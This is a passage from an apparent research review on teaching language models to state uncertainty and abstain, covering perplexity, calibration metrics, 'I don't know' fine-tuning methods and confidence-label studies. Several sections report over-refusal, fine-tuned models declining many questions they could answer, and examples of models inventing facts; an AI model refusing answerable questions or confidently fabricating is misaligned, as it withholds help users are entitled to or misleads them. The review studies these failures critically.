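A perplexity of 31 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. The researchers wrote three kinds of prompts, 92 of each.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Average perplexity |
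|---|---|---|
| Real event | The general Huo Qubing marches from Longxi | 31.3 |
| Invented event | An emperor orders Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
| Real event with an invented detail | Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying | 132.8 |

The model clearly distinguished real history from invented history. Chen and colleagues conclude that it had learned facts and not just sentence patterns, since the full text of each real prompt appeared at most once in the training data. But shorter phrases could explain part of the difference. The phrase about Huo Qubing marching from Longxi appeared 40 times in the data, while the one about conquering the Arabs never appeared. Perplexity was also measured on the prompt, not the model's answer, so the experiment shows that the model registers unfamiliar material, but not that it can detect errors in its own answers.

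The researchers measured written doubt by sampling 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and counting expressions such as "I do not know" and "I have not heard". These averaged 8.3% on familiar material and 3.5% on unfamiliar material, such as questions about modern inventions. When asked what the internet is, the model produced official-sounding prose about manufacturing in the style of the Qing dynasty.

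The source texts plausibly explain the reversal. Ministers in the old histories often begin with a formula such as "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The model learned to use the formula in the kinds of exchange where the texts use it. The texts offered no such pattern for a question about the internet, so the model answered without the formula. The argument about imitation predicts this result when hedges in the training text follow a convention instead of the writer's knowledge, although here the model learned the hedges in pretraining.

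The evidence for the reversal itself is thin. It comes from one small model, and the averages cover seven checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in a single training run. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, so they aren't seven independent tests. Chen and colleagues call the effect "suggestive rather than definitive".

They also tested four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese models, and found no significant difference in how often any of them hedged on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The Japanese models, trained largely on Wikipedia, hardly hedged. The largest GPT-2 model hedged in 2.7% of its answers to familiar questions and 4.7% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. The test used only 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, so it could easily have missed a modest link between hedging and unfamiliarity. The same model continued a sentence about the population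 of Mars with "6.6 billion people".

Chen and colleagues argue that models need an explicit training signal, such as reward-based training, before they can express ignorance. They did no fine-tuning, so their experiments can't show whether rewards are necessary or whether suitable demonstrations would be enough.

### From the signal to the wording

Larger and newer base models show a similar gap when researchers ask them directly for a confidence value. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave models four-option questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and asked about each option in turn. They measured the model's confidence using either P(True) or a percentage the model wrote.

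| Base model | ECE of P(True) | ECE of stated percentage | Brier score of P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.180 |

The stated percentage was worse calibrated than P(True) in every model, and it was mostly too high. Only one option in four is right, so a model that was never overconfident could have an ECE of at most 0.25, and five of the six models exceeded this. Confidence stated in words, on a scale from "very low" to "very high", was also badly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.27 and 0.41.

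ECE alone makes P(True) look better in this table than it is. A model that gave every option a 25% chance would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.188, the same Brier score as Gemma 3 4B. Gemma's ECE is low too, so calibration error adds little to its Brier score, and its P(True) must have barely separated right options from wrong ones. Llama 3.1 70B has a similar ECE but a much lower Brier score, so its P(True) does carry information about which options are right.

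Yet when Gemma 3 4B saw all four options together, it chose the right letter 49% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. The model had relevant knowledge that the true-or-false question did not reveal. A poor result from one method is therefore weak evidence that a model has no signal of its own uncertainty.

P(True) can also depend on whose answer the model is told it is judging. In the instruction-tuned versions of these models, it was on average 16 points higher when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented an answer as the model's own than when they presented the identical answer as the user's. The wording of a question can also change whether a model responds that it knows the answer. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but responded that it didn't know when the prompt first asked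 whether it knew the answer. On another question, it responded that it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

Developers have the best grounds for using the signal to decide where a model should hedge when the questions are short, factual and like those in pretraining, and when they measure the signal by sample consistency. On a new kind of task, they would first need to check the model's confidence against correct answers, because a model can rank its answers fairly well and still be far off in its probabilities. This check will not catch a false belief that is common in both the pretraining text and the reference answers. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their own work does not distinguish between the truth and what people say.

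## Does copying "I don't know" teach a model when it does not know?

Imitation can teach a model to abstain on questions it can't answer, provided that the "I don't know" answers in its training data are on questions the model can't answer. The clearest evidence comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They trained a model separately on two datasets with equal numbers of "I don't know" answers, and it learned to abstain more on unfamiliar questions only from the dataset that put those answers on questions unfamiliar to the model. Experts write "I don't know" on questions they can't answer themselves, which may not be the ones the model can't answer.

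### The blind guess

When a model trains on a familiar question, what it learned in pretraining helps it predict the answer. On an unfamiliar question it has little to go on, but it can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to be. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and define it as

$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P(y), s_i)$$

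Here *D*<sub>unf</sub> is the set of unfamiliar training examples, and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the demonstrated answer to question *x*<sub>i</sub>. The model has to use the same distribution *P*(*y*) for every question in the set. In imitation fine-tuning, the best such distribution gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the set.

Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns this distribution during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever a user asks something unfamiliar. This makes Schulman's argument easier to test. If developers change only the answers to the unfamiliar training questions, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions should change to match.

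The first experiment used Llama 2 7B and MMLU's four-option questions. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. One training set spread the answers evenly over A, B, C and D. The other did so only for familiar questions, and its answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C. The second model had learned to split its probability between B and C only where it lacked knowledge, although nobody had labelled those questions as unfamiliar.

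### The same number of labels in different places

The second test used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the training answers.

| Training answers | Result as test questions became less familiar |
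|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, the true answer on the rest | More "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen questions, the true answer on the rest | No change in how often the model abstained |

The second and third datasets had the same questions and the same number of "I don't know" answers. If seeing many such answers were enough to teach a model when to say "I don't know", both models should have learned it. The difference in their behaviour must come from which questions had that answer.

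This is because training rewards a model for connecting "I don't know" to its own uncertainty only if the phrase labels the questions that are unfamiliar to the model. Suppose 40% of the training answers are "I don't know". If they are assigned to questions at random, the best a model can do is give abstention a probability of 40% on every question. Its average loss on the choice between answering and abstaining is then 0.67, and even a perfect signal of its own uncertainty wouldn't lower it. If they are assigned to the unfamiliar questions, a model that ignores the signal still has a loss of 0.67, but one that uses a perfect signal can reduce it to zero.

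The same experiments on Mistral 7B gave similar results. However, the test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so the results don't show whether the model would abstain correctly on other subjects. The model may also have partly learned to recognise questions that are hard for any model, since these are often the ones unfamiliar to it. Kang and colleagues add that their hypothesis describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

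### What a reward changes

The idea of a blind guess also applies to reward-based training, where the guess is whatever behaviour earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other.

A random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, so the model should guess if abstaining scores −3 and abstain if abstaining scores 0. When abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%. The trained models behaved as predicted on both MMLU and TriviaQA. Training with rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns to abstain, because a badly chosen reward trains it to guess.

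Rewards are more useful for long answers. A developer can't replace a biography with "I don't know" if the model knows half the facts in it, and writing every biography to include only the facts the model knows would take a lot of work. Kang and colleagues added 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one, so leaving out a doubtful fact scored better than getting it wrong. Checking every fact during training was too slow, so they trained a reward model to predict the scores.

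The reward model had the same problem. When it was trained on GPT-3.5's answers, the data included true facts that it had no way to recognise as true, and it then scored unfamiliar claims far too highly. A reward model trained on answers from its own base model did not do this, because the base model's answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong and had low scores.

Training with the second reward model produced far fewer false facts than training with the first, and about as many true ones. It also produced fewer false facts than imitation alone. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the model trained only by imitation invented a small yellow dog owned by a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the second reward model described *Sam and Friends* only as a series of short films with puppets.

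### Testing the model before writing the labels

To place the labels correctly, developers have to find out before training which questions the model can answer. In three methods, they ask it the training questions and compare its answers with the correct ones.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had base models answer each question once. The main version of their method then trains the model on the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got it right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. This teaches the model to hedge. A second version teaches it to abstain by using phrases such as "It is not known" as the training answers for questions it got wrong.

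Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, point out that people can decide which requests are harmful, but whether a question is known or unknown depends on the model. They had Llama 2 Chat 13B answer each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. In their simplest method, they counted a question as known if at least one answer was right. They then trained the model to give one of its own correct answers to each known question and to apologize for being unable to answer the rest.

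The Multisample method trains the model on all ten of its answers to a question, after replacing the wrong ones with an apology. If seven of the ten are right, the model trains on seven correct answers and three apologies, so the share of apologies reflects how unreliable the model is on that question.

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a much stricter rule on a larger part of TriviaQA. A question counted as known only if all ten of Llama 2 Chat 7B's answers were right. For every other question, the training answer was a fixed reply beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".

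| Method | A question counts as known if | Otherwise the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, replacement version | The model's one answer is right | One of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known" |
| Yang and colleagues' simplest method | At least one of ten answers is right | An apology |
| Cheng and colleagues | All ten answers are right | A fixed refusal |

All three train with the ordinary imitation loss, but they first require checking the model's answers against correct ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that labels questions by how much ten sampled answers disagree, without checking whether the answers are correct. This version was generally slightly better than the original at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

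### Refusing questions the model can answer

The main failure of these methods is over-refusal, which means declining questions the model could have answered correctly. After training, Cheng and colleagues' model declined 19.2% of all the test questions even though it could have answered them correctly, and another 46.2% that it couldn't have. It answered 28.6% correctly and 6.0% wrongly.

The model knew the answers to 45.05% of the test questions. It refused 43% of the questions it knew and 84% of those it didn't. If it had abstained at the same overall rate regardless of what it knew, it would have refused 65% of each group. The training therefore connected abstention to knowledge, but it also led the model to refuse more than two in five of the questions it could answer every time.

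Under the strict rule, a question the model gets right nine times out of ten is labeled unknown, so the test counts a refusal as correct even though the model would probably have answered correctly. Cheng and colleagues found that lowering the threshold for labeling a question known made the model answer more questions but reduced the combined share of correct answers and correct refusals. This combined share was higher for larger models, at about 80% for Llama 2 Chat 70B compared with 75% for the 7B version.

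They also tried adding direct preference optimisation. For questions the model knew, each training pair ranked a correct answer above "I don't know". This raised the share of questions answered correctly from 28.6% to 39.3%, but correct refusals fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. The extra stage may have helped because imitation training never marked the model's own needless refusals as mistakes.

Yang and colleagues measured over-refusal as the share of questions the model had answered correctly before training but declined after training. On TriviaQA it was 9.9% with their simplest method and 15.9% with Multisample. Both are much lower than Cheng and colleagues' 43%, probably partly because Yang and colleagues used a more generous rule for what counts as known.

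The generous rule also has a drawback, because the model trained with the simplest method declined only 47.7% of the questions it couldn't answer, compared with 67.7% for Multisample. This makes sense if a model that always picks its most likely reply abstains roughly when most of its training examples for similar questions were apologies. Most of the examples are apologies under Multisample when more than half of the ten answers are wrong, but under the simplest method only when all ten are.

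Fine-tuning a model to abstain may mostly change how often it answers, without making it much better at identifying which questions to decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested this by comparing Trust-Align, a pair of models fine-tuned to abstain, with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. The models received retrieved documents along with the questions.

| Model | Correctly declined, of unanswerable questions | Attempted, of answerable questions | Accuracy of answers |
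|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | at least 78.7% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | at least 78.7% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

The fine-tuned models declined far more of the unanswerable questions, but they also stopped attempting most of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, correctly declined 87.7% of unanswerable questions while attempting 78.7% of answerable ones. *DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning for abstention shifts models along the existing trade-off between declining unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, but does not improve that trade-off.

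### Does abstention carry over to new subjects?

A model could learn to abstain by recognising topics or phrasings that had "I don't know" answers in training. It would seem to abstain correctly on similar questions but make mistakes about when to abstain on a new subject, where those cues no longer match what it knows.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with ParaRel, a set of factual questions in 31 domains. They trained on 15 domains and tested on the other 16. The table shows results for LLaMA 13B with the replacement version of R-Tuning. The last row is an estimate, calculated from their figures, of how many questions the base model answered correctly but the fine-tuned model refused.

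| | Domains used in training | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the fine-tuned model answered | 44.0% | 30.2% |
| Its accuracy on those questions | 87.1% | 76.1% |
| Base model's accuracy on those questions | 78.5% | 69.0% |
| Base model's accuracy on all questions | 41.5% | 34.5% |
| Base model's correct answers lost to refusals | 17% | 40% |

The fine-tuned model was still good at choosing which questions to answer in new domains. The base model was right on 69.0% of the questions that the fine-tuned model answered, twice its accuracy on the whole set. But the share of the base model's correct answers lost to refusals more than doubled, so a user who asked about a new subject would get fewer false answers and many more needless refusals.

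How well a model chooses which questions to answer also depends on whether its base model knows something about the subject. On MMLU questions in the subjects used for training, the 3-billion-parameter model answered only 5.8% and got 22% of those right, slightly less than chance. Its base model's accuracy was also close to chance, so the model had almost no knowledge on which to base its decisions to abstain.

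Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested their TriviaQA-trained models on questions people had typed into Google. With Multisample, the model declined 64.7% of the questions it couldn't answer, close to the 67.7% on TriviaQA, but over-refusal rose from 15.9% to 24.4%. With the simplest method, over-refusal stayed at about 10%, but the share of questions the model declined among those it couldn't answer fell from 47.7% to 31.0%.

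Some of the most impressive transfer results are weaker than they look. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" partly because R-Tuning models declined 87% to 99% of questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats or how long an invented animal lives. Those test sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. A model could also pass Yang and colleagues' test on scientific papers published after its training by refusing every question about a paper.

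Cheng and colleagues did include answerable questions when they tested transfer to Natural Questions, but the score they emphasise adds correct answers to correct refusals, so a model can score well while refusing questions it could answer. Their imitation-trained model scored 69.9%. The model could not correctly answer 75.35% of the questions, so refusing every question would have scored higher than any method they tried.

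Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *When Silence Is Golden*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of time-dependent questions about supplied texts. Some of the questions have no correct answer. One is who Anna Karina's husband was from 1966 to 1967, although she had divorced in 1965. The researchers then tested the models on three datasets that don't depend on time. These are the results for the 7B model after imitation fine-tuning on the easier half of TimeQA.

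| Test set | Unanswerable questions declined, before → after | Answerable questions declined, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 193 → 1,062 (of 1,531) | 19 → 330 |
| MMLU | 17 → 42 (of 240) | 60 → 92 |
| HellaSwag | 7 → 33 (of 240) | 44 → 134 |

Abstention carried over well to SQuAD, which also asks about a supplied passage. On MMLU and HellaSwag, the model still answered more than four in five unanswerable questions, and most of the questions it refused had answers. This suggests that the model learned to check whether a passage supports an answer, which didn't help much on other kinds of tasks. These results aren't direct evidence about gaps in stored knowledge, because the labels depended on the text and not on what the model knew.

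Other work mostly finds transfer difficult too. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reports that imitation fine-tuning for honesty often generalised poorly in its experiments. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned this way does not carry over easily to new domains and that further fine-tuning can erode it.

Reward-based training has given mixed results. After training with rewards on TimeQA, Zhou and colleagues' 1.5B model declined to answer only 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions, compared with 1,266 before any training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports better transfer with rewards assigned by an automatic check. Its model abstained more appropriately on rare facts and on specialist questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. The two models were trained on different tasks with different rewards, so these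 results don't show that either kind of training transfers better in general.

### Whose "I don't know" is it?

Cheng and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to copying an expert's abstentions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 7B on labels that marked what two other models, Mistral 7B and Baichuan2 7B, didn't know. The percentages below are calculated from their results and count a question as known if Llama itself knew the answer.

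| Whose gaps the labels marked | Refused, of questions Llama didn't know | Refused, of questions Llama knew |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 84% | 43% |
| Mistral | 92% | 61% |
| Baichuan2 | 97% | 81% |

When trained on Baichuan2's labels, Llama refused four out of five of the questions it could reliably answer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the labels have to come from the model being trained. But the other models' datasets also contained more "I don't know" answers, which would make any model trained on them refuse more often.

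The two effects can be separated by assuming that a model's tendency to refuse follows a bell curve, with the same spread for known and unknown questions. The refusal rates then correspond to AUROCs of about 0.80 with Llama's own labels, 0.79 with Mistral's and 0.75 with Baichuan2's. This suggests that most of the damage came from the number of refusals in the data, and a smaller part from putting them on the wrong questions. The three models are of similar size and probably find many of the same questions hard, which may be why the questions another model couldn't answer predicted fairly well which ones Llama couldn't.

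A human expert's gaps are likely to be a worse guide to what the model doesn't know. A cardiologist may be unsure about a recent trial that the model has read about many times, and certain about a local hospital's procedures that the model has never seen. The cardiologist's "I don't know" answers would then be partly random relative to the model's own knowledge, somewhere between Kang and colleagues' second and third datasets.

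Based on the blind guess, the model should abstain on unfamiliar questions roughly as often as the expert did on the training questions that were unfamiliar to the model. If the expert knows much more than the model, the model will abstain too rarely, as in the earlier example of an expert who hedged on 5 of 100 questions. Suppose the expert declines 50 of 1,000 training questions, 40 of them among the 400 that the model can't answer. The model would then abstain on 10% of unfamiliar questions and 1.7% of familiar ones. Developers could raise the rate on unfamiliar questions to 50% by including each refusal nine times, but the rate on familiar questions would then rise to 13%.

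*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had already warned that an AI shouldn't "simply imitate the responses expected from a seemingly humble and honest expert", because it should be honest about its own level of knowledge. To follow this advice with imitation alone, developers would have to replace the expert's "I don't know" with an answer where the model reliably knows it, and replace the expert's correct answers with "I don't know" where the model doesn't. They would also have to test each new base model and relabel the data for it, because a larger model trained on the old labels would learn to say "I don't know" to questions that it could answer but its predecessor couldn't.

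## Can imitation teach hedges that follow the model's own uncertainty?

Imitation can teach hedges that follow the model's own uncertainty, at least for short questions, if developers measure that uncertainty first and write the hedges to match. While "I don't know" labels only separate questions the model can answer from those it can't, the methods in this section teach percentages or graded hedges that track the model's reliability. They use essentially the same imitation loss. The results are weaker on new kinds of question, and some of the methods teach a model to report how stable its answers are, which is different from how likely they are to be true.

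### GPT-3's confidence in its own arithmetic

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3 and people find different questions difficult. GPT-3 was much worse than most people at problems such as 2 × 3 × 7, so copying human doubts would not have made it calibrated.

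They divided the problems into narrow types, such as subtractions with a certain number of digits, and had GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each type. They then labeled every answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type. If GPT-3 got 59 of the 100 right, all 100 training examples ended with "Confidence: 59%", including the 41 with wrong answers. GPT-3's answers stayed fixed, so only the stated confidence could improve.

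These labels describe GPT-3's own abilities, but only by type of problem. Labels of this kind would give the two minor composers' birth years the same percentage, though the model knows one and guesses the other. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an easy product such as 10 × 10 could get a low label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. They stopped training after about 2,700 examples because they found that further training fitted the labels better without making the stated confidence a better guide to whether individual answers were correct.

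In another version, GPT-3 expressed its confidence with one of five words. The names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better than an ordered scale from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 could evidently learn from the demonstrations which level of accuracy went with each word, without relying on the word's ordinary English meaning.

### Had GPT-3 only learned which sums look hard?

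The training problems mostly involved addition and subtraction. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on the questions with several right answers and 21% on the types of problem used in training, so to be calibrated it had to state higher confidence than it usually had in training.

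They compared the fine-tuned model with several alternatives. One was a simple statistical model that predicted confidence from three surface cues: the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Another always stated the single percentage that worked best on the training problems.

| Source of confidence | Brier score, several right answers | Brier score, multiplication and division |
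|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3, percentages | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3, five words | 0.290 | 0.127 |
| Three surface cues | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| One constant percentage | 0.341 | 0.153 |
| Token probability, no fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.104 |

Stated percentages did best on the questions with several answers. On multiplication and division, they were no better than the constant baseline, and GPT-3's token probabilities beat both. So the fine-tuned model hadn't simply learned to report its token probabilities.

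On both sets, both fine-tuned versions also beat the statistical model based on surface cues, though the version with five words was barely ahead on the first. This test is weaker than it looks, because the statistical model had never seen the new operations in the test problems and so was at a disadvantage. GPT-3 could also have used many cues other than the three tested to recognise hard problems.

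With 50 labelled examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3's stated confidence was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning. This is better evidence that the signal already existed. Fifty examples cover very few of the possible problems, so GPT-3 probably relied on features it had learned in pretraining. Lin and colleagues call their evidence for this tentative.

When GPT-3 was trained on multiplication and division instead, its percentages transferred worse to the questions with several answers, with a Brier score of 0.363. GPT-3 was so bad at the training problems that labels above 50% were rare, and the fine-tuned model seemed to output only percentages it had seen in training. Demonstrations that cover a narrow range of confidence can limit the percentages a model states later, even when the labels reflect its own accuracy.

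### Hedging each answer

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) presents Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a four-step method that measures uncertainty separately for each answer.

1. The model answers each of 5,654 factual questions ten times, with every answer drawn at random from its own probabilities.
2. For each answer, a second model counts how many of the other nine don't contradict it. That share is the confidence.
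3. A table turns the confidence into a hedge. A value between 0.7 and 0.8 becomes "quite likely", and anything above 0.9 becomes "certain". Another language model works the hedge into the sentence, or a template adds it at the end.
4. The original model trains on the hedged answers with the ordinary imitation loss.

Suppose the model names Woody Allen as a film's director in eight of ten answers and gives two other names once each. Each "Woody Allen" answer matches seven of the other nine, so it gets a confidence of 0.78 and the hedge "quite likely". The other two names match no other answer, so they get the lowest hedge. The model then trains on all ten hedged answers. Woody Allen still appears in eight of them, so training should change how the model words its answers but not how often it gives each name.

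The method needs a list of questions, the model, and tools to compare and reword the model's answers. It doesn't need the correct answers, such as who directed the film.

In the earlier example of the bridge with ten equally plausible designers, the expert's wording depended on knowledge that the model lacked. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning uses the same loss, but bases the hedge on how often the model itself gives each name. Each of the ten designers would come with a hedge expressing very low confidence, which the model can learn to predict because it reflects the model's own probabilities.

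Eikema and colleagues scored faithfulness as 1 minus the gap between how decisive an assertion sounds and the model's confidence in it. They sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and gave each bin equal weight in the average. A model that always sounds certain would score about 0.5, because its gap falls from nearly 1 in the least confident bin to nearly 0 in the most confident.

| Faithfulness on questions like those in training | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
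|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Before tuning, with a request to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| After tuning, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| After tuning, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Asking the models to hedge made them hedge more, but their hedges mostly didn't match their own uncertainty. Tuning helped much more, and it also helped on two other sets of factual questions, where the largest model scored 0.76 and 0.77. These sets differ from the training questions in style and difficulty, but all three ask for short facts.

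Accuracy fell only slightly. With hedges inside the sentence, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped from 23.6% to 21.9% on the training dataset's test questions, from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions and from 66.1% to 65.7% on TriviaQA. However, the scoring was lenient and counted an answer as right if it contained the correct name anywhere, regardless of the hedge.

That leniency matters because more than half of this model's answers on the first dataset contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". One sampled answer was that it is "almost impossible" that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*. The sentence is a guess, but a reader would take it as a denial. The hedges come from a scale for judging claims in general, which has no phrase for "this is my best guess, and it's probably wrong". Eikema and colleagues got a slightly higher score, 0.80, with another set of hedges,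 but that set also started at "highly improbable".

### A hedge attached to the wrong answer

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used a similar approach with fewer questions. They took 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and had Qwen3-8B answer each one ten times. They then assigned each question one of five confidence levels, from high confidence to a refusal to answer, based on how much the ten answers differed in meaning. They paired each question with 40 sentences that GPT-5 and three other large models had written for that level, and trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting 8,000 pairs.

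Unlike Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, this method can attach Qwen's confidence in one answer to a different answer. GPT-5 and the other models wrote their sentences around the correct answer, but the confidence level came from Qwen's own answers. One question is how old the pianist Ken Noda was when the Reagans invited him to the White House, and the reference answer is 20. If Qwen had answered "17" ten times, the confidence level would be high and the training sentence would say without a hedge that he was 20, which is the same problem Schulman described.

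| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | NQ-Open ECE | NQ-Open AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Before fine-tuning, with a request to hedge | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |

The gain was large on NQ-Open, an open-question version of Natural Questions, but small on SimpleQA, even though the training questions came from SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, asking the original model to hedge worked better than fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was also still severely overconfident when it did answer, with an ECE of 0.755. Mismatched answers may have contributed to this, but the experiment had no version with Qwen's own answers, so how much is unknown.

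### Which measure of uncertainty makes the best label?

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several confidence labels using otherwise similar training. They had a reasoning version of Qwen3-14B answer TriviaQA questions 20 times each and state its confidence as a number. They then replaced that number with the label being tested, both in the reasoning and after the final answer, and fine-tuned the base version of the same model on the edited responses.

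One label came from a probe, trained on 10,000 questions with known answers, that reads the model's activations just before it gives its answer. Other labels were the share of the model's answers to the question that were right and the share that matched the answer in the trace. A final group of traces kept the model's original stated confidence.

| Label the student trained on | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on three new datasets | AUROC on new datasets |
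|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Share of its answers that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Share of its answers that agreed | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe score for each answer | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The first row shows that training on a model's own output doesn't help if that output already misstates its uncertainty. Qwen's original confidence was far too high, and the student copied it. Each student also reproduced the errors of the label it was trained on. On the roughly 13% of questions where the probe score was far above the share of answers that agreed, agreement understated accuracy by 38 points. The student trained on agreement was too cautious on the same kind of question.

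More surprisingly, training on the probe's estimates produced a better-calibrated student than training on the model's measured accuracy, even though measured accuracy was closer to the truth. In a similar experiment on multiple-choice questions, the typical error was 0.066 for the accuracy labels and 0.255 for the probe's. But the student trained on the accuracy labels had an ECE of 0.109, compared with 0.023 for the student trained on the probe's.

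Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's score is easier to learn than measured accuracy. The probe computes its score from the activations, so a student with similar activations can learn to compute it too. Measured accuracy also depends on things that can't be read from the activations, and the student can only memorise those for each training question. To test this, the researchers ranked the training examples by probe score but took the label values from measured accuracy. The ECE on new datasets fell from about 0.23 to 0.145. When they instead took the ranking from measured accuracy and the values from the probe, it didn't fall.

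This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that randomly placed "I don't know" labels taught the model nothing about when to abstain. A label is useful to the extent that the model has some internal basis for predicting it.

The probe was much better at telling which questions the model could answer than at picking out the right answer among several to the same question, where its AUROC was only 0.65. The student may therefore have partly learned which questions are hard for models in general. Xi and colleagues also took the labels from the reasoning version and trained the base version on them, so the student learned from a closely related model's confidence rather than its own.

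### Learning from wrong answers without copying them

If developers train only on a model's correct answers, the examples will contain too few cases of justified doubt. If they include the wrong answers, the model also learns to write those. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, avoid this with a method called CalibSFT, which applies the loss to different parts of each example:

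$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning, answer}}\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{confidence}}\bigr]$$

The model trains on the stated confidence in every example, but on the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right. A wrong solution stays in the example as context, so the model learns what confidence to state after such a solution without learning to write one.

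Each answer's confidence label is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, its success rate is 0.6. Each correct attempt gets a label of (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8, and each wrong one gets (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3. The labels average 0.6 over the 50 attempts, so they remain calibrated for the question while giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

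Of these labels, 61% were exactly 0 or 1, so Wang and colleagues took 349 examples for each value. They intended CalibSFT as preparation for reward-based training, but also tested it alone on Qwen3-8B.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 |
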